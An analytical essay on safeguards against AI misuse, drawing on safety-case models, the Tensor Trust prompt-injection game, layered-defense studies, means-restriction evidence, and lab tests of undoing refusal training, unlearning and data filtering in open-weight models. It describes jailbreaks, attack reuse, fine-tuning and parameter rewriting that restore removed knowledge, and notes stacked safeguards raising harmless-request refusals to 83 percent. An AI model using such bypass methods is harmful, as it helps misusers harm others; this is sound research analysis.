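A safeguard that every determined person can eventually defeat may still prevent harm if defeating it takes long enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model based on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some threshold. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm.

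The developer pays skilled testers to get around the safeguards and records how long they need for each harmful request. Experts separately estimate how much time a novice would be willing to spend. The model combines the two:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how misusers vary in the time they will spend. An attempt is a whole project of more than two weeks, not a single request. The developer calculates the expected harm with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

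In the model, safeguards stretch p(t). Suppose a novice using an unprotected assistant would have a 10 percent chance of success after 40 days of work. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, reaching the same chance takes 100 days, and anyone who gives up sooner has a lower chance or none. A safeguard that takes an afternoon to defeat would barely change the novice's chance of success.

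Clymer and colleagues called this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and said that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose numbers that err toward overstating the risk. The model suits projects that need many answers over weeks or months. They acknowledged that it is hard to apply where a few requests can do significant harm. This seems to include much fraud, since a scammer may need only one convincing fake voice recording.

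### Attempts that affect one another

The formula bⁿ treats attempts as independent, but misusers learn from failures and copy one another's successes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that cumulative success rises differently depending on whether a person repeats nearly the same request, samples fresh variations or adapts to each refusal. A hundred near-copies of a bad request may be little more likely to succeed than one, while a person who adapts may need far fewer tries. The formula also fails across people, because once someone finds a bypass that works, others can use it without having to search for it.

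The best evidence on copying comes from Tensor Trust, a 2023 online game in which players gave a language model instructions to guard a virtual bank account and then tried to trick the models guarding other players' accounts. Players could read the attacks on their own accounts. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed all 563,349 recorded attacks, including players' tests of their own defenses. Within a week, players reused 10 percent of the attacks that had broken their own defenses, compared with 0.03 percent of similar attacks that were circulating at the same time but never reached them. In 23 percent of the successful break-ins the researchers examined, the attacker used a text they had earlier received.

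The same records helped players defend themselves. Victims who returned to the game within a week of a breach changed their defense after 78 percent of those breaches. Attacks of the same family then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against that player, relative to other defenders. The game rewarded attacks and used models that are now old, so the rates may not apply to crime. The game is still useful evidence that a successful attack can make later attacks more likely to succeed against other targets and less likely against the original one.

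Whether learning favors the misuser therefore depends partly on who acts faster. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case pays outsiders who report bypasses, buys other bypasses on black markets and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. The researchers also simulated the worst case, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any question answered as if the assistant had no safeguards. With their example numbers, risk crossed the developer's threshold three months later, so a developer that reacted within a month would be in time. This result depends on misuse projects taking months. It also assumes the published method doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse, which seems optimistic.

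Developers can improve a hosted safeguard in this way while it is in use, which isn't possible for an air bag on the road or for most other injury protection. They also can't do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Switching tools and removing the safeguard

A misuser blocked by one service can turn to another model, a hired accomplice or a method that involves no AI. This substitution further reduces the harm prevented in the illustration above. Suppose that, of the misusers the safeguard stops, one in ten of the casual ones and half of the persistent ones find another tool that works equally well. The harm prevented then falls from 49 to 32 percent. These rates are also invented, and natural experiments on blocking people who intend harm are a better guide to the real ones.

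The discount is smaller when the alternatives are worse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that answers them. The strong model can greatly improve a misuser's chances only on tasks that are too hard for the weak one. Blocking the strong model therefore matters little for a simple scam letter, which the weak model can also write, but could matter a lot for a project that needs expert knowledge.

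The car owners who disconnected their seat belt interlocks mostly endangered themselves, but a misuser who removes the refusals from an open-weight model endangers other people. The assumption that the hazard cannot remove the safeguard holds better where an intermediary keeps the safeguard out of the misuser's reach. For example, someone who sends requests to a hosted model cannot delete the host's classifier, and a scammer cannot switch off a bank's hold on a payment.

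### Layered defense and shared weaknesses

Since any single safeguard can fail, engineers often use several in a row, a strategy they call defense in depth. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025) showed in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the failure rate remains 10 percent. Dung and Mai were writing about methods for making AI systems themselves behave safely, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards against misuse.

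For two safeguards with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the general formula is

probability that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails 10 percent of the time, both fail in 1 percent of cases when ρ is 0 and in 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the right answer only in the first case.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that nuclear engineers require independent protections so that one cause cannot defeat several layers at once. Independence is hard to achieve even when people work separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent,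 because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured the problem on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. One of the seven, a classifier, cut the success rate of attacks from 74 to 3 percent, and adding the other six lowered it only to 2 percent. The researchers therefore also tested the six without the classifier. Attacks tailored to each of the six succeeded on 65 to 75 percent of harmful requests. Multiplying the six rates gives an expected success rate of about 14 percent against all of them together, but the actual rate was 57 percent.

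Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful prediction by counting only the requests on which all six safeguards had failed separately. They expected attacks on the full set to succeed 47 percent of the time, which was more accurate but still too optimistic. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. Much of the overlap in failures arose because the model answered some harmful requests readily and resisted others, whatever safeguard surrounded it. Extra layers also increased refusals on a set of harmless requests, from 8 percent for the model alone to 83 percent with all seven together.

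These safeguards all protected one model, and most of them checked the same text or the model's response to it. Safeguards that check different things should share fewer weaknesses. A disguised request that gets past a model may well get past a classifier that processes the same words, but it will not affect whether a bank releases a suspicious payment. This is a reason to add safeguards at the hosting layer and in downstream infrastructure, even if a safeguard there is weaker than another classifier would be.

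### Does harm depend on context?

To prevent misuse, a model asked for a persuasive email would need information about who will send it and why, whereas a crash sensor works the same way wherever the driver was going. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on the model layer because of this difficulty. In their example, an attacker uses AI to scan social media, pick out employees who have revealed personal details and write each of them a tailored message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the plan that connects them is in the attacker's own software, so the model cannot distinguish phishing from marketing. It would have to either refuse honest marketers or help the attacker.

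*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* extends the argument to harder projects. A misuser can get help with the difficult parts of such a project by asking a strong model innocent-looking questions, like those about the ignition switches.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the primary defenses must be downstream, where attackers have to act. Against phishing, they recommended email filters, browser protections against malicious websites, operating system security and user training. The first three are largely passive for the user, and only training depends on behavior. So their argument is mainly about where to put passive protection, and it gives no reason to prefer measures that rely on the user's vigilance.

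It is weaker for capabilities that are dangerous in almost any context. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help in making a biological weapon, and a company could give them separate access. Bengio and colleagues reported that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor have responded to such concerns by arguing that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and that restrictions on dangerous materials work whether or not the attacker used AI. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they allowed that AI may lower some information barriers, but stressed that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. That is a good reason to control materials,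 but refusals can still be useful because a project can also fail for lack of knowledge.

A hosting service can also see more context than the model. Thousands of tailored, persuasive emails from a new account in a single day are much better evidence of misuse than one such email. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example checks customers' identities, logs suspicious requests, suspends accounts that repeat them and has people review the worst cases. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that giving a model extensive personal information to help it judge a user's intent would create new security risks. Their warning applies less to activity records that a host already keeps, although close monitoring reduces ordinary users' privacy somewhat. Someone misusing the model can still hide the pattern by dividing the work among several accounts.

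Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that safeguards in an AI model create friction for casual misusers. How much harm this friction prevents depends on who causes the harm. In the illustration above, stopping every casual misuser would prevent only 20 percent of the harm. Friction could prevent much more where many people each do some damage on impulse, as may happen when teenagers make sexual images of classmates.

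Downstream defenses are hard to put in place everywhere because a great many organizations have to act, whereas a few large AI companies can protect everyone from misuse of their own services. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026 that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are often poorly defended, and that the US government is not good at the coordination needed to protect them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that downstream preparation should reinforce efforts to govern AI at its source, not replace them. The two approaches are likely to fail in different ways, so there is a strong case for using both even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about which should come first.

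### The dispute over open-weight models

If safeguards in a downloaded model are easy to remove, a government might try to stop companies from releasing powerful models for download. Narayanan and Kapoor opposed such restrictions, which they called nonproliferation. They expected enforcement to become steadily more intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also objected that restrictions would leave more applications dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders would also lose useful tools, while well-funded attackers could train their own models.

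Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, added that restrictions may move people from services that keep records to private machines and foreign providers that nobody monitors. His evidence included a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that ordinary workers get around bans when the banned tool is useful, but it is weak evidence about people who intend harm. Gomes also argued that restrictions hurt poorer countries. Most lack the computing power to train advanced models, so a model they can download and adapt may be their best alternative to depending on foreign companies.

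Supporters of restriction can answer that a misuser on a private machine can retry without limit, and a host's bans and fixes don't apply there. The amount of extra harm is uncertain because it depends on what the same person could have done with a hosted model or without AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the field's open questions.

The practical benefit of restriction is mostly time. *Open Technical Problems* cites research that puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones, while Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most. They conceded that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and thought governments should use any delay to strengthen other defenses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes acceptable risk depend on how much harm society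 can withstand, so the same model can be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another. On that view, the value of a six-month delay depends largely on whether DNA manufacturers use it to start screening orders.

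## Natural experiments on blocking people who intend harm

Someone blocked from misusing AI may give up or may do the same damage with another tool. Hardly anyone has measured how often each happens, but researchers have studied the same question for decades in suicide, theft and terrorism. In all three, people want the outcome that a barrier is meant to prevent, so they have a reason to get around it, which is rarely true in car crashes. People in a suicidal crisis resemble misusers only in this respect, and they are not wrongdoers.

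Let r stand for the share of the prevented harm that returns by another route. Then

net reduction in harm = direct reduction × (1 − r)

If r is 0, nobody switches to another method. If r is 1, the barrier changes the form of the harm but not the amount, and r can exceed 1 if the replacement is more harmful.

### What makes a natural experiment convincing

Researchers cannot ethically expose people to a lethal hazard at random, so most of the evidence on r comes from natural experiments. In these, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a new law, changes conditions for some people or places but not others, and the researchers compare the outcomes.

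The comparison is most convincing when the event was unrelated to recent trends in the harm. If a government acts because deaths have just peaked, deaths may fall afterward anyway. It also helps if the change was sudden and if, as in the better injury studies, it left a similar group unaffected. To estimate substitution, researchers must also count the harm done by other means, over a period long enough for people to find them.

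### Household gas in Britain

From the late 1950s, British gas suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide from household gas, largely by replacing gas made from coal with natural gas. They did this for commercial reasons, but it also protected people who took no precautions. In 1976, the psychiatrist Norman Kreitman described the effect on suicide.

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries, including several on the change in Britain's domestic gas. In England and Wales, gas accounted for about 43 percent of suicides in 1962–63. By 1970–71, suicides by gas had fallen by more than 80 percent and total suicides by a third. If suicides by other methods had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by about 36 percent, so increases in other methods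 offset less than a tenth of the reduction.

Some accounts leave out even this much substitution. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for example, describes a 30 percent fall in British suicides with no compensating rise in other methods. But when Lim and colleagues compared the year before the change with ten years after it, suicides by other methods had risen by 28 percent in England and Wales and 57 percent in Scotland.

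Suicides by gas almost disappeared in the Netherlands between 1962 and 1973, yet total suicides rose by 31 percent. Gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million, so substitution cannot explain most of the rise in other methods. In Belgium, the rise in other methods was nearly ten times the fall in gas suicides. Suicide must have been increasing in both countries for other reasons, and the same may have been true in Britain. If so, the new gas supply saved more lives there than the fall in total suicides suggests, but it is impossible to say how much of the rise in other methods was substitution.

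Lim and colleagues also looked for substitution across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. If people always switched methods, any fall in suicides by the restricted method would be matched by an equal rise in suicides by other methods, and a line through the data would have a slope of −1. The actual slope was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. This is good evidence against complete substitution but weaker evidence against partial substitution, because suicides by other methods varied so much between countries, for unrelated reasons, that the variation could hide a moderate shift.

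### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka banned three pesticides in stages between 2008 and 2011 because many suicides involved them. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang et al., 2017) used police records to track suicide rates after the bans. From 2011 to 2015, the rate of pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, and the total suicide rate fell by 21 percent. The rate for all other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. That rise is about 5 percent of the fall in pesticide suicides, so r is about 5 percent.

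A comparison with earlier trends gives a much higher estimate of substitution. Knipe and colleagues projected the trends of 2001 to 2010 forward and found 937 fewer pesticide suicides in 2015 than expected, but only 495 fewer suicides overall, which implies that other methods offset nearly half of the reduction. The two estimates differ because the projected rate of suicide by other methods was falling, so a nearly flat rate counts as an increase. Both totals have wide margins of error, and they come from separate statistical models whose results need not add up. Knipe and colleagues called the rise in other methods relatively modest, which fits the first comparison better than this one. Even on the less favorable estimate, the bans prevented several hundred deaths in 2015.

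The researchers considered other explanations for the fall in deaths. Farmers used less pesticide from 2010, but use partly recovered in 2013 while deaths kept falling. Health care was improving and unemployment was declining, but neither seemed likely to cause such an abrupt drop.

Sri Lanka had also banned pesticides earlier. *Policymaking 'under the radar'* reports that after those earlier bans the suicide rate fell from 47 per 100,000 in 1995 to 24 in 2005, and mentions better transport and medical treatment as possible contributors. According to *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, regulators banned one product after another as each became common in self-harm. People had evidently been switching between pesticides, and the government kept adding bans until the remaining products were less dangerous.

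Blocking one method can save lives even when people switch to another. In Samoa, suicides rose after a highly toxic pesticide was introduced and fell after it was banned, but suicide attempts did not follow the same pattern. People who attempted suicide after the ban were more likely to survive. An estimate of r should therefore reflect the harm that blocked people go on to cause, not just how many of them try something else.

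### Smaller packs of painkillers

In 1998 the UK limited how much of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) shops could sell in one pack. The limit is a weaker barrier than a ban or a change in the gas supply, because people can still get the drug with more effort.

Average deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell from 212 a year in the six years before the pack-size rule to 154 a year in the six years after. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* reported this fall and tested whether it was distinct from trends in other fatal poisonings. It found little evidence that the rule was responsible, as *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) explained. Deaths from other drugs were also declining, so some of the reduction might have happened without the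 rule.

Later figures are more favorable. Lim and colleagues calculated that suicides with paracetamol were 40 percent lower five years after the change, while suicides by other methods were about the same. But *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that researchers did not find this benefit in Scotland, where the same law applied. Total suicides can't settle the dispute, because paracetamol accounted for only about 3 percent of them in England and Wales in 1997, and even preventing all of those deaths would hardly have changed the total.

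If small packs do help, they probably help people who act on impulse. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports limits on pack size to reduce impulsive overdoses. It says the limits are unlikely to do much for people who harm themselves repeatedly, and recommends follow-up care for them.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

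Criminologists refer to substitution as displacement. They also look for the opposite effect, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in nearby places that received no extra protection. This can happen when offenders overestimate how far a new measure extends or decide that an area is no longer worth the trouble.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations included 572 checks for side effects. Of these, 26 percent found displacement of crime and 27 percent found diffusion of benefits, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the sizes of the effects, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

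The 26 percent figure measures how often researchers saw displacement, so it is not an estimate of r. It also depends on which kinds of displacement they checked for. Almost half of the checks were for movement to other places, usually nearby, and in these researchers found diffusion more often than displacement. Only 9 percent were for a change in tactics, which is probably the most common way around an AI safeguard. The center warned that some displacement is undetectable, for instance when offenders turn to internet fraud.

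A large study in Bogotá, Colombia, found more displacement than the review would suggest. In *Place Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) tested more intensive policing and better city services on high-crime streets. Crime appeared to move to neighboring streets, and the researchers could rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2 to 3 percent. The displacement was clearest for property crime. There was weaker evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5 percent across the city. The researchers suggested that crimes of passion may be easier to deter than crimes of calculation.

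### Car immobilizers

An engine immobilizer blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the engine by connecting wires. It is a better parallel for an AI safeguard than an air bag is, because it is passive protection that a determined person wants to defeat.

The European Union required immobilizers in all new cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) treated the rule as a natural experiment because it applied to cars by build date, regardless of how attractive they were to thieves. Using Dutch records from 1995 to 2008, the study compared thefts of 24 car models, adjusting for each car's age and model and the calendar year.

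An immobilizer reduced a car's risk of theft by 72 percent. Thefts of older cars without one rose by an estimated 26 percent, though this figure is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted this increase from the 72 percent to get a net reduction of 46 percent. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), a published version of the study, gives a net reduction of 40 percent.

The net effect must also depend on how many cars have the device. Suppose all cars were equally likely to be stolen before immobilizers were introduced, and that the two estimates hold at any level of coverage. If half of the cars have immobilizers, total thefts fall by 23 percent, and r is 36 percent. If nine in ten have them, thefts fall by 62 percent, and r is 4 percent because few easy targets are left. When people can choose their target, higher coverage therefore both protects more cars and leaves thieves with fewer alternatives.

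Some thieves got around the immobilizer by stealing keys or taking cars away on flatbed trucks. Thieves needed about ten years to learn to defeat the device itself by reprogramming the car's electronics, which required preparation and expertise that occasional thieves lacked. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles instead.

Old cars without immobilizers eventually go to the scrapyard, leaving thieves fewer unprotected cars to switch to. Copies of an open-weight model do not wear out, although they fall behind newer models.

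### Airport screening

In early 1973, US airports installed metal detectors and stationed law enforcement officers at passenger checkpoints. Hijackings fell sharply. The economist William Landes estimated that without compulsory screening and a higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place.

However, terrorists could switch to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analyzed quarterly counts of different kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies led to fewer hostage sieges and more assassinations in the long run. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes Enders's finding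 as a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other logistically complex attacks.

A pooled estimate gives a similar result. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies, summarizes a review of five studies in which airport security led to about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 7 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Taken literally, the two figures imply an r slightly above 1. But four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they provide less independent evidence than five separate datasets would. Counting attacks also gives the hijacking of a full airliner the same weight as the kidnapping of one person. Public Safety Canada noted in its own summary of the evidence that there were almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

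Most hijackers in this period were not terrorists. Many wanted a ransom or transport to Cuba. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) studied the time between attempted hijackings. After February 1973, the rate of new attempts by people without terrorist aims dropped by about 63 percent. The estimated drop among terrorists was 47 percent, which was not statistically significant.

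Dugan and colleagues concluded that the policies had not deterred terrorists. Their data hardly support such a firm conclusion, because they analyzed only 123 terrorist hijackings and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The metal detectors may have reduced terrorist hijackings too, as Enders and Sandler found, while leaving terrorists free to attack in other ways.

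The hijacking data also suggest a benefit that r does not capture. The rate of new attempts rose after several successful hijackings close together, but not after a run of attempts that included failures. A barrier that turns successes into failures may therefore discourage imitators.

### Measures aimed at would-be offenders

Safeguards that need the offender's cooperation are generally weak, but some rules and warnings have worked.

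After Cuba made hijacking a crime, hijackers who wanted to go there had a reason to stop, because they could no longer expect to go free when they landed. Dugan and colleagues found that the rate of new attempts on flights from the United States fell by about 39 percent after the law. They cautioned that governments had introduced several measures within a short time, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to any one of them. Enders and Sandler found that the Reagan administration's retaliation policy, adopted in the 1980s, had no noticeable long-term effect on terrorism against US interests.

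Booter services sell denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic, for a few tens of dollars a month. From late 2017 to mid-2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people in Britain who looked for these services that the attacks were illegal. Ben Collier and colleagues reported in 2019 that the number of attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on US targets continued to increase. The comparison with the United States is useful, but this was one campaign in one country, and some other change could have coincided with it.

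Randomized evidence on warnings is more mixed. In a study published in 2014, David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for hackers to break into and showed a warning message on some of them, chosen at random. The warning shortened intrusions but did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately.

The claim that misusers ignore rules is too general. Some customers of booter services are young people who may not realize they are committing a crime, and a warning gives them that information and a reason to stop. A professional criminal already knows the activity is illegal. Warnings are also inexpensive, and a company can show them to everyone without blocking any legitimate requests.

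### What predicts substitution

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with other methods and targets, and how many other opportunities they have. Career criminals and people who steal to pay for an addiction are more likely to switch than people who offend only when it is easy. In Sweden, for example, new identification requirements greatly reduced check fraud, with no sign that offenders moved to other crimes.

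The natural experiments mostly fit this account. Substitution was low with household gas, where people often acted on impulse and the barrier covered an entire country's supply. It was high with airport screening, where organized groups planned their attacks and could choose among many targets. Substitution among car thieves was in between. They had a financial motive, but protected cars were hard to steal and the supply of unprotected ones kept shrinking.

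Impulse and coverage tend to go together in these cases, so their effects are hard to separate. For instance, nobody has tested a barrier that covers every route against well-organized attackers. Estimates from Sri Lanka also vary widely, which shows that r can be uncertain even with good records.

### Applying the predictors to AI misuse

The table sorts three kinds of AI misuse by these predictors. The last column is an inference from studies of suicide, crime and terrorism, none of which measured AI misuse.

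| Kind of misuse | Intent | Alternatives if a service blocks it | Likely substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager makes sexual images of a classmate | Often impulsive | Costly if the teenager would have to install and run a model; cheap if another app is a search away | Low to moderate |
| A criminal group runs scams for money | Sustained and calculated | Many models, hired helpers and older methods | High |
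| An organized group plans mass harm | Sustained, with long planning | Few sources of expert help, but many less ambitious forms of attack | High between forms of attack, lower at the same scale |

Image abuse is the best candidate for simple barriers. Even a small delay may matter to a person who would lose interest by the next day. But the change to the gas supply protected people because it happened everywhere, and one careful app among dozens gives far less protection. Search engines and app stores can make all the apps used for this abuse harder to find, so they may prevent more of it than any single developer.

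Fraud has more in common with property crime in Bogotá. If a scammer can switch to a similar model within minutes, a block by one company may prevent little harm. Most chatbots work in much the same way, so unfamiliarity is hardly an obstacle. Switching models should do less to undermine a bank's hold on suspicious payments, because the hold applies whichever model the scammer used. Scammers can still look for a bank with weaker controls, as thieves looked for older cars.

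The airport evidence suggests that a committed group blocked from one means of mass harm will try another, though the result could be much less deadly. If safeguards on AI models and DNA orders push a group from a biological weapon to a conventional attack, r is high when measured in attacks but may be low when measured in lives. That depends on the alternative being less harmful, which was not clearly the case when terrorists turned from hijackings to assassinations. A lone novice may be easier to stop than a group, since someone without training or accomplices has fewer ways to replace the help a model refuses to give.

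## Laboratory tests of safeguards built into models

When someone misuses an open-weight model on a private machine, the only AI safeguards left are those the developer built into the model before release. Researchers can test these safeguards directly by trying to undo them and recording how much work it takes.

### How the built-in safeguards work

A language model's parameters are numbers that determine which text it produces. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. A program measures the prediction error, or loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it:

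new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little, and each training step uses it to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. Over many thousands of steps, the model learns facts as well as grammar. Fine-tuning repeats this process on new text, so anyone who has the parameters can continue training where the developer stopped.

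Refusal training follows pretraining. Developers collect harmful requests, have people or other models judge possible answers, and then train the model so that a refusal is its most likely reply to such requests. This training changes how the model responds but leaves the facts from pretraining in its parameters, which is why fine-tuning can undo it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that even people who fine-tune a model on harmless data may weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

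Unlearning also takes place after pretraining, but it aims to remove the knowledge itself. One method, circuit breaking, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Developers train the model to keep its original activations on harmless texts, but to make its activations on dangerous texts perpendicular to the original ones, which should scramble the information they carry. A similar method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations on dangerous texts toward a random direction.

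After unlearning, a model may do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge even though a little fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which researchers undid such methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and suggests that training a finished model rarely changes its stored knowledge deeply.

In data filtering, developers remove dangerous material from the training text before pretraining. In principle, the model then has no hidden knowledge for a misuser to uncover, so the misuser would have to teach it the subject from the beginning through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires suitable text as well as a computer.

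Refusal training, unlearning and filtering protect potential victims passively, because the developer does all the work before release. On a downloaded model, these safeguards last until someone undoes them, so their value depends on how much effort that takes.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each version processed 500 billion tokens from web pages and then 50 billion from a mix richer in science and instructions. Training so many versions from scratch is expensive, and the team had a computing contract worth $476,000. But it allows a clean comparison, because the filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and amount of training.

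The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 terms that another language model had extracted from papers on risky areas of biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the web pages, went straight into the training data. A classifier then checked the remaining documents and let through those it judged harmless. Building and running the filter took less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

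A strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the web pages and 9.4 percent of the later mix. Most of this material was probably harmless. In a trial on labeled documents, the list flagged 98 percent of the risky ones, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were risky. A weaker version used the classifier on the later mix and removed 5 percent of it.

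To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Random guessing gets 25 percent of the answers right, but always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

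| Model | Biology, options visible | Biology, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weaker filter | 34% | 27% | 58% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the options were hidden and somewhat better when they were visible, possibly because the remaining questions still contained clues. Filtering reduced general ability little or not at all. The weaker filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

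Circuit breaking reduced the biology scores about as much as filtering did. The two methods differed more when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about risky biology. They fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, while the longest of ten earlier tests they listed ran for 3,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by existing methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

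O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. Getting suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than computing. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues thought that collecting good fine-tuning material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The filter is therefore a bigger barrier to a novice than to a biologist who already knows which papers matter.

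In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues published a list of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They called filtering training data the safeguard that was then hardest to remove after a model's release. Studies published that autumn examined how hard it is to remove.

### Rewriting a model's parameters

Rewriting a model's parameters can make it learn faster or slower during fine-tuning without changing the answers it gives before fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tried this on the Deep Ignorance models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on questions from WMDP-Bio, then tested it on 100 other questions from the same set.

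| Model | Parameters | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | As released | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | Rewritten to learn faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn slower | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed more than half of the gap to the unfiltered one. The gap disappeared on the questions used for fine-tuning, where the rewritten filtered model answered 69.3 percent correctly and the unfiltered model 68.9 percent. Slowing the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one, even though nobody had removed any of its knowledge.

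A developer cannot prove that a model is tamper-resistant by fine-tuning only the version it plans to release, because an attacker can rewrite the parameters before fine-tuning, which takes little time and no new data. A convincing guarantee would have to hold for the fastest-learning version an attacker could make.

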